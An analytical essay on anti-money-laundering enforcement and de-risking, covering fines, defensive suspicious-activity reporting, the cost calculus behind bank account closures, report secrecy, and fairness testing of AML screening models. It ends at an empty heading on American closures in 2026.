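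The case partly supports the asymmetry. U.S. Bank saved money on reviews, most of which would presumably have cleared honest customers, and the authorities punished it for what it missed as a result. A bank that finds its alerts too expensive to review therefore has to hire more people or have fewer customers who set off alerts. But U.S. Bank got into trouble because it left the limits in place for years while its own tests repeatedly showed they were wrong, not because an occasional launderer had slipped through. Another bank could therefore avoid the same punishment without reporting everything.

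Other famous cases also involved more than marginal failures. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving most of its transaction volume unmonitored for years. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures that had let Mexican drug traffickers launder money through the bank. BNP Paribas's $8.9 billion penalty in 2014 was larger than those of U.S. Bank, TD Bank and HSBC combined, but it was for violating US sanctions. Better thresholds would not have prevented those violations, because the bank had set up elaborate payment structures to disguise where money came from, according to *Top 14 Biggest AML Fines of All Time*, a list by the software vendor Sanction Scanner.

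BNP's penalty often appears in lists of AML fines, and this makes the AML rules look more expensive to break than they are. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) separated the categories in *Recent Trends in Correspondent Banking Relationships* (2017). It added up fines of $100 million or more that authorities had imposed on banks since 2009:

| Breach | Fines, 2009–2017 |
| --- | --- |
| Sanctions | $14.5 billion |
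| AML rules | $6.0 billion |
| Tax | $4.5 billion |

AML breaches account for 24% of the money in these three categories. BNP's penalty alone is about three-fifths of the sanctions figure. The IMF noted that the high-profile cases involved banks with years of serious violations or intentional evasion of sanctions. It cited US authorities as saying that bank managers correct about 95% of compliance deficiencies without any enforcement action or penalty.

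A bank that makes an honest effort therefore runs only a small risk of a large fine. Yet the same IMF paper gives reasons why banks might act as if the risk were bigger. Some global banks still found US expectations unclear or thought that individual examiners applied them unevenly, which could lead them to carry out more checks than they needed to. Some also treated other banks' settlements as a guide to what regulators really wanted, although those settlements may go beyond what the law requires. The worst outcomes are also more serious than a fine. A foreign bank that loses its US licence may be unable to process dollar payments, and managers in the United States and Britain can face personal liability. Takáts's model assumes that a bank cares only about average outcomes, so a real bank that fears a ruinous loss, even an unlikely one, would start reporting weak cases at a lower fine than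 the model implies.

There is also evidence that fines do banks little harm. Ferwerda and Zwiers (2021) collected 713 penalties on 36 international banks between 2006 and 2019. Penalties for a bank's own misconduct were associated with worse performance, but penalties for failing to stop customers' abuses were not, and they conclude that banks can even profit from deficient AML controls. *‘A rounding error’* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, also argues that AML fines fail to change how banks behave, and that liability has to reach "the right people". If so, this section's title needs a qualification, because shareholders may barely notice a penalty that ends the career of a compliance officer, and compliance staff recommend thresholds and write reports.

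In the worked example, the bank compares the expected fine with the $50 cost of a report and leaves out any harm to an honest customer. Even a modest expected fine can therefore tip the decision toward reporting.

### Do penalties produce worse reports?

Takáts found the American record consistent with the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report suspicious activity rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet money laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN worried that banks increasingly believed the way to avoid scrutiny was to "file more reports", whether or not the activity was suspicious, a practice it called defensive filing.

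FinCEN's statement is good evidence of what officials saw. The national figures are weaker evidence because they cover only a few years, during which the attacks of September 2001 changed both the law and investigators' work. The prosecution count also includes only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so it would not reflect a report that helped convict a drug trafficker of a more serious crime.

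*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) followed 736 Italian banks through 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them, and 192 inspections led to disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine. The study compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change over the same period at uninspected banks. It gave more weight to uninspected banks that had resembled the inspected ones beforehand in size, region, type of business and reporting.

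After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports, or 3.6 more per quarter. Most of the increase came from banks that supervisors had disciplined. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates each from 0 to 5. Reports rated 3 or more rose by 1.7 per quarter and the rest by 1.6, and the share with a high rating did not change significantly. If the banks had filed more reports only to protect themselves, most of the extra ones should have had low ratings.

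Banks also rate their own reports, and by their ratings quality improved, with high-risk reports rising by 17% and low-risk ones by 7%. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have worked harder to find risky transactions, or may have wanted to look as if they had. The agency's ratings show no such improvement, so the second explanation remains possible. The mismatch also suggests that adding a score to each report only partly fixes coarse communication, since a nervous bank can inflate the scores.

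Supervisors did not randomly choose which banks to inspect, so some unmeasured difference between inspected and uninspected banks could explain part of the result. The published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), adds data on what investigators did with the reports and again finds that the increase was not concentrated among poor-quality reports.

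This is strong evidence against the idea that any extra pressure on banks just produces useless reports, but it is compatible with Takáts's model, in which fines improve reporting up to a limit. Italian banks in 2012 and 2013 were probably below that limit, and many small ones filed only a few reports a quarter. Their response to an inspection is a poor guide to how a global bank responds to news of a penalty of several hundred million dollars.

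Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues reach a gloomier view of Italy in 2009–2012, just after it gave banks more discretion over what to report. In their model a bank weighs the evidence for and against a customer and reports anyone above a certain bar. The model also covers criminals, who launder money if the extra profit exceeds the extra risk of punishment. That extra risk is the expected sanction multiplied by

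P(report | launderer) − P(report | honest customer).

Suppose a bank reports 90% of launderers and 10% of honest customers. Laundering then raises a customer's chance of being reported by 80 percentage points. If the bank lowers its reporting threshold until it reports 99% of launderers and 60% of honest customers, the difference falls to 39 points. The bank is better protected against a fine, but the threat of a report deters laundering less, because honest customers are likely to be reported too.

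Reports rose relative to banking activity in each year of the study. The Italian agency dismissed 7.5% of the reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7% in 2009. From this and other evidence, dalla Pellegrina and colleagues infer that banks lowered their threshold for reporting and filed more false positives. The share dismissed then fell to 4.0% in 2011, which the researchers attribute to a new computer system at the agency, not to better reports.

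The jump in dismissals is evidence of poorer reporting, but the rest of the argument is shaky. The study measures the bar for reporting by the number of reports relative to local crime, so the bar falls almost automatically when reports rise. The text associates a higher bar with less laundering, but the coefficients in the regression table indicate the opposite. The study also had no data on missed cases, so its claim that they declined rests on its model. The evidence therefore supports only a surge of weak reports for a year or two after the rules changed, while banks were still learning to apply them.

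The Netherlands seemed for a while to have escaped the problem. Dutch banks and other firms report "unusual" transactions, and the financial intelligence unit decides which are suspicious. Unger and van Waarden found that these reports, excluding money transfers, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. The unit judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be suspicious. Convictions for laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. In the United States, by contrast, banks' reports roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007.

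Unger and van Waarden connect this with mild Dutch enforcement. The maximum fine for failing to report was €150,000 and the chance of being fined was almost nil, whereas American authorities had fined several banks $24 million or more. They doubt that the United States could simply copy the approach, because heavy penalties and frequent lawsuits are part of its wider legal culture.

The comparison fits Takáts's model but does not isolate the effect of fines. In 2005 the Dutch authorities also raised the amount above which banks had to report certain transactions automatically, from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced reports whatever the level of fines. The agency could also check reports against police, tax and social security records, so its good leads were partly due to those records. Total reports, including money transfers, rose between 2006 and 2007, mainly because two large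 transfer firms had become subject to the reporting duty.

Dutch banks did not stay restrained either. The Dutch central bank, DNB, has since written that the number of unusual transactions reported by banks "has risen sharply", and that banks have tightened their policies on which customers they accept and when they end a relationship.

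## When closing an account is cheaper than monitoring it

Unlike the bank in Takáts's model, a real bank can close its customers' accounts. An account that sets off many alerts costs the bank money every month and carries some risk of a penalty, and closing it ends both.

### The exit rule

A bank that counts only its own gains and losses will drop a client when

R < D + nk + pF.

- R is the yearly revenue from the client, after the ordinary cost of running the account.
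- D is the yearly cost of due diligence, such as checking the client's licences, reading its AML programme and visiting its premises.
- n is the number of alerts the client sets off in a year, and k is the cost of handling one.
- F is the size of a possible penalty, and p is the extra chance of that penalty that the bank accepts by keeping this client.

McGough (2016) reaches much the same rule in *Evaluating the Impact of AML/CFT Regulations*, a student thesis at Duke University. McGough gives the expected value of serving a money transfer operator as p(π − C − F) + (1 − p)(π − C), where π is the profit before compliance costs and C is the cost of compliance. This simplifies to π − C − pF, and the bank should stop serving the operator when the result is below zero.

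In this hypothetical example, a money transfer operator's account initially carries a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a $100 million penalty.

| | At first | 60% fewer alerts | Fewer alerts, double the penalty risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Due diligence | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Alerts at $50 each | $30,000 (600 alerts) | $12,000 (240 alerts) | $12,000 (240 alerts) |
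| Expected penalty | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Result for the bank | −$15,000 | +$3,000 | −$7,000 |

Alerts are the largest cost at first, so more accurate software could make this account worth keeping. But with 240 alerts a year, the account breaks even when the chance of a penalty is 1.3 in 10,000, so the bank would have to distinguish a risk of 1.0 in 10,000 from one of 1.3 to know whether to keep the client.

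No bank can calculate exactly when closing an account is cheaper than monitoring it. *Drivers & Impacts of Derisking*, a 2016 study by Artingstall, Dove and colleagues for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found no generally agreed way to measure laundering risk and reported that banks do not explicitly calculate how likely a large fine is. The cost comparison therefore describes the pressures on a bank better than the calculations its managers actually make.

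Since p is a guess, news about another bank can change it. One bank near the Mexican border told GAO that many banks in the region had stopped serving cross-border businesses because of the action against HSBC in 2012. McGough argues that p is high for money transfer operators because a bank will probably miss something among so many transfers. But American authorities mostly punish inadequate systems, as in the U.S. Bank case, so one well-run client may add very little to p. Regulators have tried to reassure banks that the fines punished serious failures in the fined banks' own controls, not the presence of such clients. Artingstall and colleagues found no evidence that these reassurances had changed banks' behaviour.

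Better software also costs money. About two-thirds of the banks that GAO interviewed for its 2019 report said their compliance costs had risen, and eight institutions mentioned upgrades to their monitoring software. For the invented account, an upgrade that removed 60% of the alerts would make the client worth keeping only if the account's share of the cost was less than $3,000 a year.

### Why small clients are the first to go

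Alerts and penalty risk tend to grow with a client's business, but much of the due diligence does not. A bank has to read a firm's AML programme whether the firm has three shops or three hundred.

Suppose the costs of alerts and penalties rise and fall in proportion to revenue after the cut in alerts. They take 55 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving 45 cents toward the $15,000 of due diligence, so the client is worth keeping only if it brings in at least $33,300 a year. If only 20 cents were left, the minimum would be $75,000. Before the cut, alerts and penalty risk used up the whole $40,000 of revenue, so growth alone would never have made the client profitable.

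One large British bank told Artingstall and colleagues that back-office compliance checks cost £1–2 for a new personal customer and £6–7 for a small business if nothing needed escalating. An alert raised the cost to £10–40 per customer, and referral to a senior expert to over £100. An outside investigator's report on a client cost £7,000–20,000, which few small accounts could earn back.

Some banks also require a minimum revenue from customers in certain sectors, or treat a firm's size as a sign of how well it complies. In its summary of the British study, the Association of Corporate Treasurers gives these as possible reasons why small firms lose accounts more often than larger ones in the same sector.

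Closing accounts can also raise the compliance cost of each remaining customer. At one foreign bank in Britain, compliance staff tripled while the number of customers fell. Artingstall and colleagues estimate that the yearly compliance cost per customer rose from £60–70 to over £300 in less than two years. Tripling the staff alone would have raised it to only about £200. The rest of the increase must have come from higher costs per employee or from having fewer customers.

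The bank could charge the firm more. If the firm in the example sent 100,000 transfers of $200 a year, an extra 15 cents on each would cover the original loss of $15,000. Yet Artingstall and colleagues found that banks had little interest in passing on compliance costs according to risk, even where a customer might have paid to keep the account. They call this a form of market failure. They also note that criminals would gladly pay for access, and that banks consider some risks too great to reduce at any price.

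A shortage of staff can lead a bank to drop even profitable clients. One large British bank decided that it did not have enough staff to monitor all its clients, and reduced their number. A bank with too few staff has to consider how much each client earns it per alert. The money transfer operator sets off 240 alerts and earns the bank $12.50 per alert. A company that earns the bank $1,000 a year and sets off two alerts earns it $500 per alert, so the bank would keep that company.

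### Why banks drop whole categories

The exit rule applies to one client at a time, but a bank may not know which clients are risky. Suppose it has 20 money transfer operators. Eighteen would each earn it $3,000 a year and two would each lose it $40,000, but they look alike on paper. If the bank keeps all 20, it loses $26,000. It could identify the two bad clients by visiting every firm, but at $5,000 a visit this would cost $100,000, and the bank earns only $54,000 from the 18 good clients. Dropping all 20 costs the bank nothing, so that is its best choice, even though 90% of the clients are profitable. Visits would be worthwhile only if they cost less than $2,700 each.

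Banks near the Mexican border described decisions of this kind to GAO. One no longer offered accounts to money services businesses, such as money transfer operators and currency exchangers, because it lacked the staff to visit them and check their AML controls. Another had stopped serving used-clothing wholesalers because their customers crossed the border to buy pallets of clothes with cash, and the bank could not tell where the cash came from.

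In GAO's survey, about 75% of banks in the border region limited or refused accounts for money services businesses. When asked why they limited or refused accounts for types of business considered high-risk, about 80% of banks said one reason was that the type of customer drew closer attention from regulators. That reason applies to every firm of the type, however well it is run.

British banks told Artingstall and colleagues that they judged customers individually, and the researchers found no open policy of refusing an entire sector because of laundering risk. But a bank that judges customers individually can still remove a group. It scores them all on the same few characteristics, such as country, sector and product, and sets a score above which a customer is too risky or needs special approval. Customers above that score therefore tend to be in the same kind of business or come from the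 same places.

Country scores have an especially broad effect. Suppose a bank uses the invented scorecard described earlier and drops customers who score eight or more. If it raises one country from two points to three, every customer with that country and five other points reaches eight on the same day, even if nothing else about them has changed. Customers can't lower the country score by sending the bank better records, because it reflects conditions such as the quality of the country's police and courts. Banks also use much the same guidance and public rankings, so a customer rejected by one bank may get a similar score at the next.

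It is hard for a customer to get back below the threshold. The bank needs solid evidence that the customer is safer than its score suggests, which Artingstall and colleagues compare to proving a negative. The bank's internal rules also tend to let front-line managers apply stricter controls than the compliance department requires, including refusal, but not looser ones. A policy that permits money transfer operators under demanding conditions can therefore become a ban in practice at a branch whose managers don't want the trouble. Large banks sometimes give smaller banks that depend on them lists of unwanted types of customer, which spreads the exclusion.

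McGough adds that a bank that leaves a market will find it harder to return. Banks learn what normal business looks like by serving many similar clients, so each client a bank drops leaves it with less information for judging the others. The argument is plausible, though McGough supports it mainly by analogy with mortgage lending.

Specialisation can reverse this, because a bank with many similar risky clients can spread the cost of expert staff over them, but only if it hires enough people to check them all. GAO describes a community bank that served 80 money transfer operators and was found by its examiners to manage the risk appropriately. By contrast, an examiner described another bank that had only four compliance staff for nearly 70 money transfer operators and more than 200 cheque cashers.

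### Closure after repeated reports

A bank may also close an account because it has reported the customer to the authorities. GAO's survey of border banks, published in February 2018, found that almost 80% had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Of those banks, an estimated 93% gave the filing of suspicious activity reports as a reason. This was also the most common reason for closing money transfer operators' accounts, cited by 30 of the 40 banks that had closed such accounts in the same years.

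Some banks close an account automatically after a set number of suspicious activity reports. Of 19 border banks that GAO interviewed, three generally did this, after between one and four reports. Two others automatically reviewed the account instead. The rest described no such limit, though some said reports could contribute to a closure. One federal examiner told GAO that banks generally had automatic closure policies. The interviews suggest that the examiner overstated how common these policies were, at least near the border, but 19 banks are too few to give a national figure.

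No U.S. rule requires a bank to close an account after filing a suspicious activity report. Regulators do expect a bank to decide in advance how it will escalate cases with repeated reports, including when it will close the account. Closing an account after a fixed number of reports is an easy way to meet that expectation. Examiners in all eight of GAO's discussion groups said they did not tell or advise banks to close such accounts. But officials at one bank said an examiner had suggested that they consider closing a money transfer operator's account because of the reports about it.

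Repeated reports on the same customer are weaker evidence than they look. Produce importers near the border, for example, often wire money to Mexican farmers, who may withdraw it in cash at once to pay their workers. This can resemble laundering, and it may happen every harvest. Suppose a bank has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly reporting an honest importer. If it judged independently each time, only one honest importer in 10,000 would collect four mistaken reports, but if it repeats the same misunderstanding, the figure is close to one in ten.

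Defensive reporting makes this worse. Some banks admitted to GAO that they had filed reports to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they thought the activity was suspicious. These reports still count toward an automatic limit, so a bank could close an account even though nobody there believed the customer had done anything wrong. GAO suspects that some closures after reports are de-risking for this reason, but it has no estimate of how many.

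### Secrecy about reports

The importer could correct the mistake by showing the bank the farmers' invoices, but has no way of knowing about it. American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them or to disclose anything that would reveal the report. The customer cannot challenge the report or ask the bank to withdraw it, and may not know which payments prompted it.

There are good reasons to keep suspicious activity reports secret. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other federal agencies, says that disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file the reports.

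Banks usually withhold more than the ban requires, though. A bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the payments that worried it. It may also tell a customer that it is closing the account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity, provided it does not reveal that a report exists. This is allowed even if an informed customer could guess that there was one. In the importer's case, the bank could lawfully ask why the farmers withdrew the money so quickly.

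But a bank has little reason to explain a closure, because a careless explanation can break the law and silence does it little harm. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says that what banks tell customers when taking action is "typically minimalist". Another law firm, Sidley, notes that the new statement creates no duty to explain a closure, and that banks that say more take on a new risk of saying too much. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that explanations should be compulsory.

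In Britain, banks must give customers 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing most accounts opened since 28 April 2026, according to *Account frozen or closed*, a guide from Banxta, a company that helps businesses find accounts. The rule does not apply if the bank suspects serious crime or cannot complete its checks, so it may give the least help to customers whom the bank wrongly suspects.

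### Where software decides and where people do

Automated alerts are common, but GAO's interviews do not document banks automatically closing accounts because of them. Border banks said their staff generally investigated alerts by hand. Even the banks that set a fixed limit for closing accounts counted reports, which come after that investigation. Software therefore influences whom the staff examine, and the staff's reports can then trigger a closure under a rule that managers wrote. Some reports may also begin with a tip from an employee or the police, so the survey figures on reports cannot be used to count the closures that began with an alert.

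Evidence about automated freezes is much thinner. Sanctions screening automatically holds up individual payments, but freezing a whole account is a different step. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) describes a precious-metals dealer who was suing Bank of America over about $50,000 that he said he had been unable to access for 18 months. The case shows how much a freeze can harm a customer, but not how often software freezes accounts without human approval.

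Decisions by managers at a few large banks affect many people. Eighteen banks told GAO that they had together closed 1,098 money transfer accounts in 2016, 601 of them at one very large bank. In Britain, two large banks were together closing about 1,000 personal and 600 business accounts a month because the customers posed more risk than the banks were willing to accept. But Artingstall and colleagues relied on the information banks chose to give them, and the FCA acknowledged that the study could not give a complete picture of closures.

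Some of these decisions need no alert. Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency found that large banks' policies on reputation had disadvantaged customers because of their views. Such a policy can exclude a customer before the monitoring software has processed any of their payments.

The claim that the cost of alerts drives banks to close accounts is partly an inference. Nathan Sheets, a senior US Treasury official, said in a 2015 speech cited by GAO that banks had told the Treasury they closed accounts mainly because the risks had become too expensive to take on, and less because they could not manage them. That explanation is close to the exit rule, but of the 40 banks that closed money transfer operators' accounts, only 12 said compliance costs had made this type of customer unprofitable. Of the 29 banks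 that limited how many such accounts they held, 20 gave that reason. Cost may therefore matter more when a bank decides how many of these clients to accept than when it ends an existing relationship. Neither figure separates the cost of alerts from other compliance costs, so they cannot show how many accounts banks would keep open if the software raised fewer false alerts.

GAO also compared counties across the United States. A county whose banks filed 200 suspicious activity reports per $1 billion of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a bank branch in the following year than a county with no reports. The comparison controlled for income, age, population growth and several other differences, but it cannot separate the cost of compliance from the effect of crime, since both may be higher where banks file more reports. Of ten border banks that discussed their branch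 closures with GAO, six said AML compliance had played no part, while four said its cost could be a factor.

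## Which customers are flagged and dropped

People can lose their bank accounts even in countries with plenty of banks. Whyte (2024), in *Debanked*, a paper for a British free-market think tank, lists the customers most likely to lose theirs: sex workers, racecourse bookmakers, charities, cryptocurrency firms, small companies that deal with developing countries, expatriates and people in public office. Whyte argues that most of them are honest, but that finding out which ones would cost a bank more than their accounts earn. This is the same reasoning as the exit rule, and it doesn't require prejudice. In October 2023, for example, Barclays stopped serving British citizens who lived abroad, and it gave no public reason.

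Migrants and people whose names resemble those on sanctions lists are missing from Whyte's list, but screening can single them out too.

### How a neutral rule picks out a group

A rule can flag one group far more often than others even if it doesn't use group membership. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, 10,000 of whom were born in a certain country, and it flags everyone who sends money there every month, wherever they were born. If 60% of customers born there and 1% of the others do so, the rule flags 6,000 people from the group and 9,900 others. The group then makes up 1% of the customers and 38% of those flagged.

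Other common inputs have similar effects. A waiter who earns tips deposits more cash than an office worker. A bank that scores place of birth, which passports show, may treat a naturalised citizen as a risk because of a country they left as a child. Several risk indicators can also apply to the same person. The FATF's warning signs include a new account held by a customer from abroad. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, point out that international students may match this description and also have good reasons to send or receive money across borders.

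Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. British law forbids banks to discriminate by race or religion, and the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) notes that the ban includes indirect discrimination.

Name screening can also affect groups unequally. Hussein and Husayn are two spellings of the same Arabic name, but Hassan is a different name. Suppose a sanctions list includes a man called Hussein Mahmoud, and a bank compares names using the simple measure described earlier, which divides twice the number of shared letters by the total number of letters in both names.

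| Customer | Total letters, with the listed name | Shared letters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husayn Mahmoud (same name) | 27 | 11 | 22/27, or 81 |
| Hassan Mahmoud (different name) | 27 | 11 | 22/27, or 81 |

At a threshold of 80 both customers raise an alert, and at 85 neither does. With this measure, the bank cannot catch the other spelling of the listed man's name without also flagging every Hassan Mahmoud. If it has 60 customers with that name, one entry on the list produces 60 false alerts, while an entry for someone with a rare name might produce none.

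A table of known spellings would separate this pair, and dates of birth would clear most of the 60 customers. But a payment message may not include the payee's date of birth, and the same person's next payment can trigger another alert.

Representatives of Muslim communities told the FCA they were worried that banks were more likely to reject applicants with a "Muslim-sounding" name. The FCA reported this concern but did not establish whether it was true. It expects firms to check whether particular groups fare worse when applications are screened automatically.

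### Testing a model for unfairness

Multerer and colleagues, mostly from the Swiss research institute IDSIA and one from the bank UBS, tested whether machine-learning models treat payments differently because of the sender's country. Real bank data is confidential, so they used data from an economy simulated by IBM, with 515,088 accounts and 5,078,345 transactions over 18 days. Of these transactions, 5,177 (about 0.1%) are labeled as laundering.

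The data did not include each account's country, so the researchers inferred it from the name of the account's bank or, if that failed, from the currency the bank used most for outgoing payments. They also gave each account an activity score that rises with the number and total value of its transactions.

They then asked how often a model would flag the same transactions if the senders came from a different country. They used the United States as the baseline and split the effect of changing to country a into two parts:

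direct effect = E[Ŷ(a, M_US)] − E[Ŷ(US, M_US)]

indirect effect = E[Ŷ(a, M_a)] − E[Ŷ(a, M_US)]

Ŷ is 1 if the model flags a transaction and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over all transactions. M_US is the activity score the account would have in the United States, and M_a is the score it would have in country a. Suppose a model flags 10 of 10,000 transactions when the senders are American. It flags 13 when only the country label changes, and 15 when the activity scores change as well. The direct effect is then three extra flags, or 30% of the baseline, and the indirect effect is two, or 20%.

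Multerer and colleagues generally regard a direct effect as unfair if it is more than negligible. An indirect effect may be acceptable, because it comes from what the account does. They applied the test to a model made of decision trees (XGBoost) and two neural networks (GIN and PNA) that also learn from who pays whom. The effects below are relative to each model's American baseline and cover 21 other countries:

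| Model | F1 score without and with country and activity data | Median direct effect | Range of direct effects | Median indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 0.15, 0.19 | −1% | −53% to +43% | +51% |
| GIN | 0.20, 0.42 | −14% | −79% to +590% | −14% |
| PNA | 0.56, 0.58 | +9% | −14% to +46% | −15% |

GIN gained the most accuracy from the added data and had by far the largest direct effects. Multerer and colleagues see this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But three models are too few to establish a general pattern. PNA, the most accurate of the three, had much smaller direct effects than GIN, so a bank may be able to avoid much of the unfairness by choosing a better model.

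Changing the sender's country to the United States altered only 0.14% to 0.21% of the models' decisions, but the models flag a similarly small share of transactions in total.

The largest direct effect, +590%, is for accounts labelled as Saudi Arabian. The data is simulated, so the country names are only illustrative. In this data, 0.45% of transactions from those accounts were laundering, compared with 0.10% of those from American accounts. When activity is included, GIN flags 5.4 times as many transactions with the Saudi label as with the American one, close to the 4.5-fold difference in laundering. Under the test, GIN's use of the country is therefore unfair even though the country did predict laundering. The French label is a clearer case of unfairness. French and American accounts had the same laundering rate, but the direct effect for France was +171%, although an indirect effect in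 the other direction cancelled most of it.

The definition is also too lenient in one respect. Under the invented rule about monthly transfers, birthplace would have no direct effect on the result, because the rule depends only on behaviour. The rule would therefore pass the test if the bank considered those transfers a legitimate sign of risk. XGBoost has a similar profile, with a median direct effect close to zero and a median indirect effect of +51%. The law on indirect discrimination covers neutral criteria of this kind, so a bank could pass the test and still discriminate unlawfully.

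These results don't show that a real bank's model is unfair. The study uses simulated payments and inferred countries, and a single activity score stands in for all the account behaviour that depends on country. For the neural networks, it changes the country labels but leaves the network of payments unchanged, although people in another country would probably pay different people. The data also contains no countries from the official high-risk lists, where Multerer and colleagues would expect to find bias.

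### Two closures in Europe

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, examined two cases with the news agency AFP and describes them in *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* One is that of Atilio Andrade, an Ecuadorian who runs a small remittance business in Valencia, Spain. His bank blocked the accounts he used for the business and never told him why. He moved to a second bank, which froze his accounts almost immediately. After months of asking, he learned that the second bank had mistakenly classified his money transfers as currency exchange. An expert told AlgorithmWatch that banks consider currency exchange high-risk, so the mistake might have triggered the automated screening. Andrade needed two years to resolve his case.

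The first bank denied using artificial intelligence to close accounts. AlgorithmWatch then obtained compliance documents showing that the bank used automated systems to detect possible money laundering. When confronted with the documents, the bank said it did use algorithms in its decisions but that a person always made the final decision.

A bank could truthfully give both answers if its software flags customers by simple rules and its staff decide which accounts to close. But the first answer would mislead a customer about how the case began.

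The other case involves Koffi Agodjro, an imam in France and a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics. He was in the Olympic Village when he learned that the bank handling his mosque's finances had closed his account. The bank did not explain why, and the French interior ministry told him that the same thing had happened to others. Muslim groups like his have repeatedly had to open accounts at new banks.

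AlgorithmWatch concedes that it cannot confirm whether an algorithm caused either man's account closures. It calls such errors "very common", but two cases are not enough to show that. Agodjro's bank may not have made an error at all, since nobody outside the bank knows its reason.

The compliance chief of the French bank La Banque Postale told AlgorithmWatch that between 17,000 and 20,000 people assess alerts in Paris alone. He believes they protect customers from mistakes. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, said bank investigators prefer to err on the safe side because they fear blame if a laundering case later emerges.

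### Charities working in conflict areas

A charity that sends aid to a war zone shows several warning signs at once. The money goes to a high-risk country, often to small partners the bank has never heard of, and the partners may have to spend it in cash. Armed groups under sanctions may operate nearby, so the bank has good reason to check where the money ends up.

Representatives of British charities told the FCA that they struggled to answer banks' requests for information. Several said a bank had required every signatory on an account to come to a branch when the signatories changed. Banks have difficulties too, such as dealing with one charity the FCA heard of that had more than 100 trustees.

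The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), a review of 34 banks and payment firms, named not-for-profit organisations, digital asset firms and trustees as the business customers that faced the most refusals, suspensions and closures. This suggests that charities have more trouble than most business customers. The review gives no closure rate for charities and does not separate those that work in conflict areas, so it cannot show what share of aid groups have lost accounts.

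British firms must try to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, a rule that covers charities with a turnover below £1 million. Larger charities have less protection, and they probably include many of those that run big aid programmes abroad.

### Cash businesses near the Mexican border

Banks in the southwestern United States handle a lot of cash. In 2016, branches near the Mexican border filed nearly 30% more reports of large cash transactions than branches in comparable counties of the same states, according to GAO. They also filed three times as many suspicious activity reports as branches elsewhere in those states.

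Among types of business, border banks most often reported dropping small ones that take a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and used car dealers. More than 70% of the banks closed at least one such account for AML reasons between 2014 and 2016.

This figure counts banks, so it doesn't reveal how likely a given restaurant was to lose its account. Some banks also gave GAO numbers of closures for 2016:

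| Accounts at border branches | Banks that gave figures | Closures | Closures at one very large bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 15 | 5,396 | 4,402 |
| Business | 16 | 901 | 457 |

Two very large banks made most of the closures that GAO counted inside and outside the region. These closures came to less than 0.5% of the two banks' accounts, but those accounts include ones held by customers far from the border, so the share of border customers who lost accounts could have been much higher.

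BloombergQuint's *The U.S.-Mexico Border Is Becoming a Banking Desert* describes Chuck Thomas, whose produce business lost its longtime Chase account in 2014, during his busy season. Thomas was puzzled because he did no cross-border banking. A bank that judged him by his trade and location would have treated him like an importer, though Chase may have had another reason for closing the account.

An estimated 72% of border banks limited or refused accounts for foreign businesses engaged in cross-border trade, compared with 85% of banks elsewhere, though the margins of error overlap and fewer than half of the banks in GAO's sample answered the survey. Still, the comparison suggests that banks across the country avoid these customers and that border towns suffer more because they have more of them.

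### How many accounts British banks close

Britain has an official count of customers whom banks drop because of financial crime. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) gives these totals, among others:

| Year | Customer relationships ended |
| --- | --- |
| 2016/17 | 45,091 |
| 2018/19 | 189,801 |
| 2020/21 | 340,133 |
| 2022/23 | 317,290 |
| 2024/25 | 453,230 |

The total grew tenfold in eight years. Whyte puts the number of UK bank customers at about 160 million, including companies and some foreigners. On that count, the latest annual figure is about 0.28% of customers, or one in 350.

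Even with an average this low, the rate could be much higher in a small group. If a group made up 1% of customers but 5% of these closures, about 1.4% of its members would lose an account each year. The official series has no breakdown by group, so it cannot show whether any group has a much higher rate.

The series also mixes innocent customers with guilty ones. Banks include any closure for which financial crime was the main reason, including those of customers who committed crimes such as benefit fraud. Whyte writes that about half of the 343,000 closures in 2021/22 happened because the bank could not satisfy itself that the customer was innocent of financial crime. This conflicts with the FCA's definition, under which financial crime was the main reason for all of them.

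The FCA's 2023 review covers closures for any reason, including closures of unused accounts. In the middle half of the firms, closures over 12 months ranged from 0.2% to 3.4% of personal accounts and from 1.0% to 6.9% of business accounts. Among personal customers who lost or failed to get accounts, firms reported British expatriates most often. But firms can easily identify expatriates by their foreign addresses, and Brexit had made some banks less willing or able to serve them. The firms could not provide complete figures for other groups, and the FCA believes it has undercounted these groups.

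### The American closures of 2026

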